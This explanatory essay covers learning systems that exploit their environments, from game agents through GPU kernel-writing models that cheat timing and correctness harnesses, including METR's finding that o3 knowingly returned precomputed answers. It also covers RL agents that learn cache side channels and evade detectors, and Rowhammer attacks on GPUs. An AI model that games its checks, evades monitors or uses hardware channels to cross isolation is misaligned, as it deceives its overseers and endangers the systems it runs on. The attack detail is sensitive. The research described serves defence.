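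Agents trained to fight small battles in the video game *StarCraft II* learned to leave the area in which they could control their units. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought quite well. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going to plan until the team looked at what the agents were doing. The agents could learn that crossing a certain line on the map led to victory without representing the program that fought for them.

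An exploit can raise an agent's average score without working every time. The *Q\*bert* network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in their starting conditions, but a few very high scores brought its average to about 263,000 points. The networks from two other training runs with the same settings averaged about 16,700 and 5,100.

An agent will keep using an exploit only if it brings more reward than the alternatives the agent has found. In Minecraft, an agent learned to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. It got the reward, but the item was useless for making better tools. Another version of the agent, which had first learned from recordings of the opening minutes of human games, did not adopt this exploit. It could already make the basic tools, and they led to larger rewards later.

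Some learned habits can look like a deliberate attempt to deceive the experimenter. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds still rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Responding to an input in this way requires no concept of a test or an experimenter. Ofria then made the inputs match those of the normal environment, and the organisms evolved to perform speed-increasing tasks only some of the time, which let some of them pass the test.

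### Learned simulators and stronger search

Sims warned in a 1994 paper, quoted in Langdon's bibliography of the field, that simulation bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures." "Inevitably" was too strong, because the *Q\*bert* bug had gone unnoticed for decades and only one of those three training runs shows the huge scores that it produced. But the warning has become more accurate as search methods have improved.

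In a 2024 experiment, an agent playing the dungeon game *NetHack* exploited a fault in the program that checked whether it had completed its task. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. To encourage exploration, the researchers gave the agent an extra reward based on a language model's judgments of what looked like progress. The agent succeeded 40% of the time without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so that monsters on the screen kept changing their appearance. When a monster next to it happened to look like the Oracle, the program recorded a success. Earlier agents had not found this loophole, and the researchers suspected that better exploration had exposed their agent to rarer parts of the game.

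Some simulators are now neural networks that have learned to imitate a world from recordings of it, rather than programs with hand-written rules. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one network to compress images from the game *Doom* and another to predict what would happen next. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the simulation these networks produced. The controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing and put out fireballs as they formed, a strategy that fails in the real game.

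The controller also received the predicting network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This made the flaws easier to exploit, although the state held information about the simulator and not about the computer running it. A learned simulator is also harder to repair. Sims could replace a faulty method of calculation, but a learned model can be wrong wherever its recordings were sparse, and no single line of code causes those errors.

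Unlike the tic-tac-toe network, agents built on language models also start with knowledge of computers, memory and crashes, which they learned from text. Such an agent might play the distant move for the student's reasons, but an observer could not tell from the move alone whether it did.

### How far down the exploits went

None of these exploits used a physical effect in the hardware. The tic-tac-toe network came closest, but it relied on a memory limit that worked as designed. The evolved radio used a physical effect, but it was a real circuit rather than a simulated one. Programs rewarded for running fast on a real GPU are closer to the case of a sandboxed agent, because their score depends partly on a physical clock.

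Part of the reason is that software faults are easier to learn to exploit than rare memory errors, which don't reward small improvements in behavior. In Sims's simulator, free energy was available at every step, and a creature that twitched a little faster gained a little more of it.

But if a hardware exploit had occurred, it would probably be missing from the record. These stories come from researchers who noticed something odd and, in most cases, traced its cause. A strategy that depended on the state of one machine might fail when they tried to repeat it, and they could easily attribute the failure to noise.

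## Code-writing agents rewarded by the clock of a real GPU

Since early 2025, several groups have rewarded AI systems for writing programs that run fast on a real chip. These groups deliberately make the score depend on the hardware, which affects it only by accident in most simulators.

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs thousands of calculations at once and does most of the computation in training and running AI models. A program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel. Fast kernels are hard to write because the programmer has to fit the work to the chip's memory and arithmetic units, so companies would like language models to write them. A test program, called a harness, can judge the results automatically. KernelBench, a widely used set of tasks, has 250 neural-network computations written in PyTorch, a standard programming library. Its harness runs each kernel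 on random inputs, compares the outputs with PyTorch's and measures the elapsed time, according to *KernelBench*, an introduction by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which built the task set.

### A physical measurement in the reward

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a language model on such tasks. A kernel with wrong outputs scored zero, and a correct one scored

*S* = 0.3 + *T*PyTorch / *T*kernel,

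where *T* is the measured running time. A correct kernel that only matched PyTorch's speed earned 1.3, and one that ran twice as fast earned 2.3.

Running time depends on *z*, the state of the hardware, so *z* affects the reward of every correct kernel. The designers want the model to learn from the hardware's permanent properties, such as how quickly the chip fetches data from memory, but not from temporary conditions, such as the chip being cool or idle.

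In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the same kernel's running time varied noticeably between runs, which threatened to destabilise training. They gave each test a GPU to itself and kept measuring for 30 minutes. They also ran the kernel and the PyTorch version in random order, because the second program to run benefits from data already in the cache. They still occasionally saw large false speed-ups, which they attributed to "GPU turbulence", so they repeated any result above threefold on a second GPU.

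Picking the kernel with the fastest measured time makes such errors worse. Among a hundred equally fast kernels timed with a random error of 5%, the one that measures fastest will look about 12% faster than it is. Copying that kernel gains nothing, because the random error changes with each timing. But a system can learn to exploit an error that recurs whenever a kernel does a certain thing, and the harnesses contained several such errors.

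### Sakana's fast kernels

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, named after CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. Language models drafted kernels, which are programs that run on a GPU, and a harness tested them. The prompt for the next drafts included up to five of the correct kernels, sorted by speed. The system selected among kernels, as in evolutionary search, and never changed the models' parameters.

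*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks. The median speed-up on those 186 was 1.52 times, and a few exceeded 50 times. The company advertised speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for common operations.

A Twitter user who tested the kernels found that some had passed without a proper check of their answers. Sakana called the cause a "memory exploit in the evaluation code". Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reports that the system had reused results from an earlier PyTorch run. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists this kind of exploit as a common one. The harness first computes the right answer with PyTorch, which leaves it in the GPU's memory. When the kernel then allocates space for its output, it may get the same block with the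 right answer still in it, so a kernel that does nothing can pass in almost no time.

Sakana apologised within days and said it had strengthened the harness. It described the extent of the damage slightly differently in its paper ("a small percentage of cases") and its public statement ("a number of cases"). The company's follow-up study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), includes kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) had to screen the fastest kernels in Sakana's archive of about 30,000 for cheating before it could compare its own results with them.

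A huge speed-up can still be genuine. Sakana claimed a speed-up of about 57 times on a task that multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one, and Li and colleagues' system legitimately reached 64 times on the same kind of task. A diagonal matrix is zero off its diagonal, so the kernel can multiply each row of the other matrix by a single number and skip the multiplications by zero.

### Training on measured speed

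Li and colleagues went further than Sakana by training the model itself on measured speed. In their first training runs, 82 of the 250 kernels (32.8%) exploited a fault in the timing. A GPU can process several queues of tasks, called streams, at the same time, but the harness timed only the main one. The kernels moved work to other streams, so the clock stopped before the work was done. The resulting 18-fold overall speed-up was entirely false.

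Other kernels solved a smaller problem than specified or reused a stored answer, although the instructions forbade this. Outside users also found a kernel that returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the harness read the answer, after the clock had stopped. With these loopholes closed, the system's average speed-up was 3.12x and its median was 1.42x.

Baronio and colleagues first tried a small model, which often copied the PyTorch code it was supposed to replace. Their training method drew 16 kernels per task, subtracted the group's average score from each score and divided by the standard deviation. If fifteen kernels fail and the sixteenth scores 1.3 by copying PyTorch, its adjusted score is +3.9. If eight legitimate kernels had scored 1.3 and eight had failed, each success would have had an adjusted score of only +1. A model that can't yet solve a task therefore gets an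 especially strong push towards any cheat it stumbles on.

Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model, but it sometimes rewrote only the trivial operations and left the computationally heavy ones to PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any kernel that used PyTorch's ready-made operations. The final model solved 82% of test tasks, up from 56%, and its kernels' average speed rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times PyTorch's.

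GPT-5, a far stronger model, produced similar cheats when the company Makora trained it to write kernels. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, gave incorrect kernels zero and correct ones a reward that rises towards 1 as the speed-up *s* grows:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − *s*)).

A program that handed the job back to the standard software and ran at its speed would have earned a reward of 0.55. A genuine kernel running at the average speed of GPT-5's kernels before training, 0.73 times the baseline, would have earned 0.48. Tehrani and colleagues found six types of cheat, and in all of them the program appeared to use a new kernel while the standard software did the work. Some programs defined a kernel and never ran it, and others used one to add zero to a finished answer. The team blocked these cheats with an automatic check that the program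 launched its kernel, and with a second GPT-5 as judge. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0%, but average speed rose only to 0.81 times the baseline.

### NVIDIA's count

*SOL-ExecBench*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, breaks down such exploits in detail. The team ran coding agents on 235 tasks in rounds, and each round could build on valid kernels from the one before. The harness and an AI judge rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for exploits.

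| Exploit | Rejected | Share of all submissions | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task required | 259 | 6.4% | Faster low-precision arithmetic on the chip, and a lenient check |
| Replacing the harness's own timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Harness software |
| Moving work to a stream that the clock did not cover | 100 | 2.5% | Harness software |
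| Saving the answer during the check and returning it during timing | 67 | 1.6% | Harness software |
| Less common types | 29 | 0.7% | Harness software |

### How much depended on the hardware

By this count, 44% of the rejected submissions relied on a property of the chip. A GPU calculates faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, but with larger rounding errors. The harness has to tolerate some error because two correct programs may round differently. A kernel can therefore pass by computing in 16 bits and converting the answer to 32 bits at the end.

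Whether this is cheating depends on what the designers intended. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision on some tasks if the answer is accurate enough. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats one reduced-precision mode, built into NVIDIA's recent chips, as normal practice. The original KernelBench left this mode off when it timed PyTorch, so a kernel that only turned it on looked like an improvement. Turning it on for PyTorch too made the baseline more than 1.5 times faster on 24% of the tasks.

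The exploit that relies on leftover answers in memory also depends on the machine. The chip keeps old data until something overwrites it, and the software that hands out memory may reuse the same block. The exploit would fail on a system that wiped each block first. It is an inward leak, since the result of another computation reaches the kernel's output through memory. Of all these exploits, it is the closest to a substrate effect that an optimiser could treat as physics, because a kernel that leaves its output unwritten can score well even though its code doesn't specify where the answer comes from.

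The chips worked as designed in both cases. None of the exploits these groups list used heat, a memory error or a side channel, although researchers have trained other agents directly on cache timings. As in the simulators, software faults offered larger and more reliable gains.

An exploit that worked on only one chip might also have gone unnoticed. Li and colleagues re-timed kernels with large gains on a second GPU, so if the exploit's gain was large, they would have rejected it as timing noise.

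### What the agents represented

Language models are trained on a lot of text about GPUs and test programs, so they can represent a test harness, unlike Layzell's transistors, which could not represent a radio. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives good evidence that OpenAI's model o3 represented its harness.

METR asked o3 to write a fast kernel. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed and returned it. The program also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish. When METR asked whether this plan matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its cheating did match the user's intention.

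The program's comments are stronger evidence than the ten answers, because a model may recognise cheating in a finished plan without having considered it while making the plan. The comments were part of the exploit, and they describe the scorer, the precomputed answer and the plan to do no GPU work. OpenAI also ran METR's detector on o3's private reasoning from earlier tests, and METR found similar explanations in the cases it reviewed. So o3 represented a grading program that was outside its task, and it could tell that the user wanted something else.

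Some of o3's cheating looks more like habit. In a programming-contest task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist, and METR suspects it learned to do this in training. On another task, o3 still planned to cheat in most of 20 attempts after METR added an instruction not to. Its cheating rate was 0.7% on a broad set of software tasks and more than 43 times as high on a set of AI research tasks, where it could usually see the whole scoring program. A habit of cheating can coexist with an accurate model of the grader.

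For most kernels, no one has asked the model to explain the code, but the code itself gives some clues. A program that replaces the harness's timing function has to name that function, so whatever wrote it had some representation of the clock. But using several streams is a normal way to speed up a GPU program. A model could try it for that reason, earn a high reward because of the timing fault, and learn to do it more often without any representation of the fault. The 82 kernels in Li and colleagues' experiment could have arisen with or without such a representation.

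A kernel can also pass by accident. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes one that seemed to run 104 times faster than PyTorch on an AMD chip. It requested 256 bytes more fast memory than the chip allows. AMD's software at the time gave no warning, and the kernel returned meaningless numbers after 0.02 milliseconds. It passed because the check allowed errors of 0.001, while the correct output was 16,384 probabilities of about 0.00006 each. Even a list of zeros would probably have passed. The program contained nothing aimed at the harness and looked like an honest attempt with an arithmetic mistake.

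Wafer's engineers noticed the impossible speed and threw the kernel out. A system like Sakana's would have ranked it first among the correct kernels, and the models would have drafted variations on it. Selection would then have favoured an effect of unwritten memory that nobody, including the model, had represented. An unattended search can therefore build on a hardware exploit that first appeared by chance.

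### Repairs to the harnesses

The simplest repairs each remove one exploit. The harness in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) keeps PyTorch's output in memory until the check is over, so no kernel can be given the block of memory that holds the right answer. Wafer now runs each kernel several times on the same input and rejects it if the outputs differ at all, because leftover data changes from run to run. This catches the accidental kernel even with AMD's older software.

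Lin and colleagues combined many such measures. Their harness fixes the GPU's clock speed, clears its cache before every timed run and gives each run fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses. It also checks that nobody has replaced the timing functions, and it bans multiple streams, which prevents legitimate kernels from using them too. A person still reviews any kernel before it becomes a new standard for comparison.

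Another test is to compare the measured time with the chip's physical limit. Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on NVIDIA's H100 chip. The job takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so any time below 0.138 milliseconds must be false. This test would have caught Wafer's kernel, but it misses cheats that produce a believable time.

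Changing the reward can limit what a false speed-up earns. *CUDA Agent* (2026) bases the reward on one of four scores, from −1 to 3, instead of on the kernel's raw speed-up. A kernel with a false hundredfold speed-up therefore earns no more than any other kernel with the top score.

Better evaluation has sharply cut the reported gains. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written a kernel for an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The kernel checked for the test's input size and, when it matched, returned the input unchanged. Every test input was positive, so the kernel passed, with a speed-up of 374 times. When Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests with negative, larger and smaller numbers and used a faster baseline, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times. On tasks that combine several operations, almost all of the fall came from the faster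 baseline, so much of the apparent progress on those tasks had come from comparison with slow code rather than from cheating.

*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) put kernels into complete AI systems and timed the whole system, which leaves fewer ways to cheat. Models succeeded on 18.71% of the tasks on average and barely sped up the systems. Agents that can test and revise their work do better. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a University of Washington team won a first, a second and a third prize at the May 2026 contest with kernels that coding agents wrote without human edits.

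Longer searches give agents more chances to exploit flaws in a harness. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the share of optimisation runs that improved the visible score without improving performance on held-back tasks rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. This measure also counts kernels that fit the visible tests too closely, so it overstates deliberate cheating. Prompting the agents to criticise their own work cut the rate on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some settings but raised it in others.

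No one knows how many exploits the repaired harnesses still miss. Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that new exploits appear after each repair and are often harder to detect. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it also rewards cheating that the monitor can't see, and suggests using each detection to repair the scoring program instead. Tehrani and colleagues' training is vulnerable to this problem because a cheat that fools their judge keeps its full reward.

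## Learning systems trained to find leaks in processors

The kernel-writing systems earned rewards for speed, and most of the exploits they found were in software. Other researchers have rewarded learning agents for finding leaks in the processor itself. Their aim is defensive. Chip makers keep much of a processor's internal design secret, and testers want to find its leaks before attackers do. The experiments show that a small network that starts with no information about computers can learn to use a side channel if people set up its environment in the right way.

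### What access time reveals

A processor can calculate much faster than main memory can deliver data, so it keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Reading data from the cache (a hit) takes much less time than fetching it from main memory (a miss). The cache soon fills up, and new data then replaces old data, including data from other programs that share the cache.

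Suppose the readers in a library share a small shelf at the front desk, and the other books are in the basement. A reader who left a book on the shelf and now has to wait for it knows that someone else's request pushed it off. If each subject has its own place on the shelf, the reader also knows the subject of the book that was requested. Most caches similarly allow each memory address only certain places, so a program that gets a cache miss on its own data can narrow down what another program read.

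Nakanishi and Akiyama (2025) explain in *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* how this can expose an encryption key. Many encryption programs look up values in a table, and the key determines which entries they read. Someone who learns which entries a program read can reconstruct the key, even though the program gave only correct answers and the hardware worked as designed.

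Such attacks have been public knowledge since at least 2005, but adapting them to a new processor is laborious. An attacker needs to know how a full cache chooses which data to discard, and chip makers rarely publish this rule. Working it out by experiment can take up to 100 hours.

### A guessing game with a cache

*AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) turns the search for cache attacks into a guessing game for a reinforcement learning agent. In each round, the environment secretly picks the memory address that a second program, the victim, will read. In some versions, the secret is whether the victim reads anything at all. The agent can read one of its own addresses and see whether the read was a cache hit or a miss, let the victim run, or guess the secret, which ends the round. Some versions also let it clear an item from the cache. The agent gains 1 point for a correct guess, loses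 1 for a wrong guess, and loses 0.01 for every other action.

The score in this game rises gradually as the agent improves, as it did for Thompson's circuits, because even partial information about the secret raises the average. With four possible secrets, an agent that guesses blindly averages −0.5 points. Ruling out one secret raises the average to −0.33, and ruling out two raises it to zero, before the small penalty for actions. An agent that always identifies the secret within ten actions scores about 0.9.

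Luo and colleagues tested agents on 17 combinations of simulated cache and attack conditions, and the agents found a working attack for every one. Most of the attacks belonged to known types, but some were shorter than the textbook versions. In one game with four possible secrets, the textbook attack checks four places in the cache. The agent checked only three, which is enough because a victim that touched none of them must have touched the fourth. Other attacks contained reads that served no purpose.

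The game was harder when a simulated cache discarded data at random, because no fixed series of actions always worked. The agents adjusted to what they observed and still guessed correctly 94% to 98% of the time, in rounds of 16 to 19 steps. They needed only seven steps when the cache used one common, predictable rule to choose what to discard.

The method also worked on three real Intel processors, though most of their discarding rules are undocumented. Within several hours, the agents found attacks that identified the secret at least 99.3% of the time.

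Blind search would rarely find such attacks. For one standard attack on a part of the cache with *N* places, Luo and colleagues estimate that the number of random attempts per success is

*M* = 2(*N* + 1)^(2*N* + 1) / (*N*!)².

A random search would need about 20 million attempts, or 369 million steps, to find an attack on a cache with eight places, while the learning agent needed about a million steps. For sixteen places, the estimate for random search rises to about 180 trillion attempts. The comparison may favor the agent, since it could use any attack that worked, but random search clearly becomes hopeless as caches grow.

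### Defences as part of the game

Luo and colleagues also trained agents against defences. One was a proposed cache design that lets a program lock its data in the cache so that no other program can push it out. An earlier formal analysis had found this design secure when the two programs share no memory. An agent found a leak after about an hour of training. The leak came from the cache's record of how recently each item had been used, a record that the analysis had left out of its simplified model. Human researchers had recently reported the same leak.

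Another defence was a monitor trained to recognise attacks from patterns in memory use. It detected 99.7% of textbook attacks and 71.5% of attacks by agents that had trained without it. When detection reduced the agents' reward, the rate fell to 0.33%, though they also made about a quarter fewer guesses per step. The penalty taught them to evade the monitor, an effect METR has warned about in language models. The agents could learn this without any concept of a monitor, because some patterns of reading memory lowered their reward.

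*MACTA* trained attackers and detectors against each other in an extended version of the game. The detectors caught 97.8% of attacks of a kind not included in their training. The attackers evaded a detector they had not trained against up to 99% of the time.

A penalty also led to the most original attack. Some detectors look for an unusual number of cache misses in the victim program, so Luo and colleagues ended the round and deducted points whenever the victim had a miss. The agent then combined two recently published attacks in a new way. The researchers recognised the combination as new and made it practical by extracting the useful part and extending it by hand to larger caches. They tested it as a covert channel on four Intel processors, where it carried information 22% to 71% faster than an earlier attack of the same family.

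Nakanishi and Akiyama penalised actions that left the simulated cache unchanged, which cut training time by 28% in the best case and 4.84% on average.

### A search through a processor's instructions

The agents in the guessing game had only a few kinds of action. In a later experiment, an agent could use most of a processor's instruction set to look for a different kind of leak. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work may already have changed the cache. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks recover secrets from these changes.

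In *μRL*, Tol, Derya and Sunar (2025) trained a small neural network to find new leaks of this kind on two Intel processors. The agent built short programs one instruction at a time, up to ten instructions. It could choose among 12,598 instructions on the older processor and 3,996 on the newer one. On the older processor, there are about 10⁴¹ possible ten-instruction programs, far too many to test.

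After each choice, the agent observed its program so far and readings from the processor's performance counters. These count internal events, such as discarded work, and chip makers provide them to help programmers tune their software. In simplified form, the reward was

reward = (bad speculation + leaked bytes) / number of instructions.

Bad speculation, which is calculated from the counters, measures work that the processor started and threw away. To detect leaked bytes, Tol and colleagues built a test that planted known data and checked whether discarded work had left traces of it in the cache. They then repeated the check with speculation blocked, to confirm that speculation had caused the traces. A program scored −10 if it caused an error when they read the counters.

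Leaks are so rare that a reward for leaked bytes alone would have been zero for almost every program. Discarded work is more common and varies in amount, so rewarding it probably led the agent towards programs that were more likely to leak. Layzell had similarly awarded points for a strong signal, which gave evolution a first step towards an oscillator.

The longest training runs lasted 4.5 days on the older processor and 10.5 days on the newer one. The agent's average reward rose over time, and it learned to avoid programs that caused errors. Tol and colleagues then studied the highest-scoring programs by hand and identified eight mechanisms that, as far as they knew, nobody had documented. In one, the processor sometimes kept working ahead past an instruction that is supposed to prevent this. Some mechanisms leaked on only one of the two processors, so they depended on the particular hardware,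 as Thompson's circuit did.

Each of these eight mechanisms could be part of an attack, but none is a complete attack by itself. Tol and colleagues used one of them to read a chosen value from the operating system's protected memory, but they first had to switch off a Linux protection designed to prevent this.

### Agents that already know about processors

Agents built on large language models start the same kind of task with a great deal of knowledge. In *ProcReverser*, Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave a team of these agents questions about hidden features of a processor, such as whether it predicts a certain kind of memory access. The agents designed experiments, wrote test programs and interpreted the measurements. On a single attempt, they answered 81.3% of the questions correctly for a commercial chip and 83.0% for a simulated processor.

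The commercial chip's design is public, so the language model may already have known some of the answers. The result on the simulated processor is better evidence of discovery, because Lyu and colleagues varied the processor's settings and hid them from the agents. During development, the agent that interpreted the results sometimes accepted an explanation without the controls needed to rule out others. The researchers therefore required the agents to record what each explanation predicted before running the experiment.

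Rowhammer is a fault in which reading memory can corrupt it. In June 2026, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues reported in *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses* that AI agents had achieved their goals against seven deliberately weak Rowhammer defences, no matter how much of the design the researchers withheld. In October, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* described tests in which OpenAI's agents were asked to pass messages between isolated virtual machines and did so through shared hardware.

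All these agents were given tasks explicitly about a processor or a defence, and their language models already contained knowledge of such things. Their results therefore can't show whether an agent would find a leak without knowing what a computer is. The small networks are much better evidence on that question.

### The cache as the physics of a world

For the agent in the guessing game, the cache's behavior is part of how the world works. The agent receives coded records of its recent actions, the hits and misses that followed, the number of steps taken and whether the victim has run. None of these codes means "processor", "victim" or "secret" to the network, since those are words the researchers use to describe the game.

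Someone could rename every part of the game without changing what the agent learns. Reading an address could become pulling a cabinet drawer that either slides or sticks. Letting the victim run could become ringing a bell, after which a stranger opens one drawer and the agent has to guess which. The numbers and rewards would be the same, so training would produce the same behaviour. Someone watching the drawer game would probably think the agent had learned how the cabinet works, and would have no reason to suspect an attack on a computer.

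The training algorithm is model-free, so what the agent learns most resembles a flexible habit. To guess correctly, the network must keep track of what the hits and misses imply about the secret. Luo and colleagues analysed the attacks but not the networks' internal workings, so no one knows how the network represents this information. But the agent doesn't need a concept of another program, or of a boundary between programs that it is not supposed to cross. The researchers had to inspect the attacks to find out which were new.

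The experiments on real processors matter most here. In a simulated cache, a programmer writes the rules for hits and misses, so the leak is part of the specified world, like the walls in hide-and-seek. On the Intel processors, the physical chip produced the hits and misses. The agent received the same two signals in both settings, and the same basic method worked in both. Nothing in its data distinguished a rule of a simulated world from a property of real hardware.

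The agent that chose instructions is slightly weaker evidence because it observed its programs as numbers produced by a language model. Those numbers may have reflected what people write about particular instructions, including their security problems. But the small network learned how to use them only from its reward, which was a sum of wasted work and matching bytes.

### What the designers supplied

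The agents learned without any concept of security because the people who built the games understood it. The table compares what those people provided with what an agent usually has in an ordinary simulated world, such as a driving game.

| What the agent needs | Luo and colleagues | Tol and colleagues | An ordinary simulated world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine control of the hardware | Reads of chosen memory addresses | Choice of individual processor instructions | Moves such as "turn left", which the simulator converts into millions of operations |
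| A signal from the hardware | A hit or miss for each read | Performance counters | Pictures or positions, usually with no precise clock |
| Something to detect | A victim program that runs when the agent chooses | Known data planted by the test | Other programs, if any, that run at times the agent does not control |
| A reward for the leak | Points for guessing the secret | Points for discarded work and leaked bytes | Points for the task, such as staying on the road |
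| Protection from noise | Attacker and victim in one process on one core, and special software to measure the cache | Repeated runs of each program | Whatever else the computer happens to be doing |

The missing signal is probably the greatest obstacle. A cache miss forces a fetch from main memory, which takes roughly a ten-millionth of a second. A game that draws sixty pictures a second spends about 17 thousandths of a second on each, so one miss would lengthen that time by less than one part in 100,000. Even if the game reported how long each picture took, the agent couldn't distinguish the miss from other delays. It might notice hundreds of thousands of misses together, for example when a crowded scene no longer fits in the cache. But it would be learning about the load on the machine, as in the ball game with thick air, and not about what another program had read.

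A reward for finding leaks matters less for an agent with a world model, because it can learn patterns that earn no reward. A model-free agent would learn about a leak only if it helped with its task, and knowing which memory address another program has read would not help it drive a simulated car.

Neither experiment measured how much each kind of help contributed. For instance, neither replaced the hit-or-miss signal with only the total time for a round. The experiments show that agents can learn to use a side channel as physics under very favourable conditions. Tests that removed some of the help would show how much of it the agents need.

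Some agents outside security research already have part of what the table lists. The kernel-writing systems had fine control of the hardware, and their reward depended on time measured by a physical clock. Nobody rewarded them for learning about other programs or asked them to look for leaks, but some still found and used the right answer left in the GPU's memory.

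## Memory errors that a program can cause by reading memory

The cache attacks let one program learn what another had read, but they did not change the other program's data. Rowhammer, a fault in ordinary memory chips, can let a program do that. A program that reads its own memory often enough can flip bits in nearby memory that belongs to another program or to the operating system. Permission checks don't prevent this because the program is allowed to make every read.

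For an agent in a simulated world, such a fault would be an outward leak. It would also be an inward leak if the altered data included the agent's score or the position of an object.

### How reading one row disturbs another

Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row of cells every few hundredths of a second. To read a bit, the chip has to activate the whole row that contains it, which slightly disturbs the rows nearby. One activation does no harm, but thousands between two refreshes can drain a neighbouring cell so far that the chip reads the wrong value. The next refresh then writes the wrong value back. In some cells a charge stands for 1 and in others for 0, so bits can flip in either direction.

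The fault has become easier to trigger as manufacturers have packed smaller cells closer together. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues report that the first flips took about 139,000 activations in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in its successor DDR4, and as few as 4,800 in a low-power type.

Operating systems keep programs apart by giving each its own set of memory addresses. Hu and colleagues point out that these addresses are a software abstraction that leaves out the physical properties of the memory chip. Two programs can have separate addresses while their data sit in neighbouring rows of the chip.

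### Attacks from web pages and over networks

Yoongu Kim and colleagues described the fault in 2014, in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*. A year later, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien showed on Google's security blog that a program could use the fault to take control of an operating system. Their program ran as native code, which the processor executes directly.

Later attacks did not need native code. Rowhammer.js (2016) caused bit flips from JavaScript, which browsers run in a sandbox that hides physical memory addresses. Throwhammer (2018) caused them by sending requests to the victim's computer over a network.

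A simulator, like a browser, stands between a program and the memory. These demonstrations show that such a layer doesn't necessarily prevent Rowhammer. But the people who designed the attacks understood the layer and could work out which memory accesses a script or a network request would cause.

### Flips in GPU memory

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (*GPUHammer*, 2025) were the first to cause bit flips in the memory of a GPU on a separate card. They tested four of the many memory sections, called banks, on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card. After about 30 hours on each bank, they had found a total of eight bits they could flip.

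The team arranged for a weak bit to fall inside one of a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Flipping that single bit cut the average accuracy of five image-recognition networks from 71% to 0.08%. Each weight was a 16-bit number in a binary form of scientific notation, and the flip changed the highest bit of the exponent. This multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.01 becomes about 655.

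Two of the four bits tested had almost no effect because they were among the less significant digits and changed a weight by at most 6%. The accuracy figures are also the worst of 50 attempts, each with a different weight stored at the weak bit, although eight attempts were enough on average to destroy more than 99% of the accuracy.

In 2026, three teams took over the host computer by using bit flips to corrupt the tables that control which memory each GPU program may use. Hu and colleagues gave an ordinary GPU program access to all of the computer's main memory in about a minute. *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) extended the attack to the RTX 3060, a common desktop card. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the GeForge team caused 1,171 flips on that card and 202 on the A6000.

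Both attacks required the computer's IOMMU to be off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, and Schneier notes that it is off by default. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, took control of an A6000's host computer with the IOMMU on. They also stole secret encryption keys from another program and cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to zero by altering one instruction in the software the model used.

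Google paid them a reward of $600. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, Google can pay $43,000 for serious flaws in its Chrome browser, so the company apparently did not consider the danger very high.

### Past the error correction

All these attacks assumed that ECC, the memory's error-correcting code, was off. This is realistic, because ECC slows the A6000 by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default on such cards. In each 16-byte block of data, ECC on these cards can repair one wrong bit, or detect two without repairing them.

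NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence, which was reasonable while flips were rare. If *n* flips fall at random among *B* blocks, the number of blocks with two flips is about

*n*² / 2*B*.

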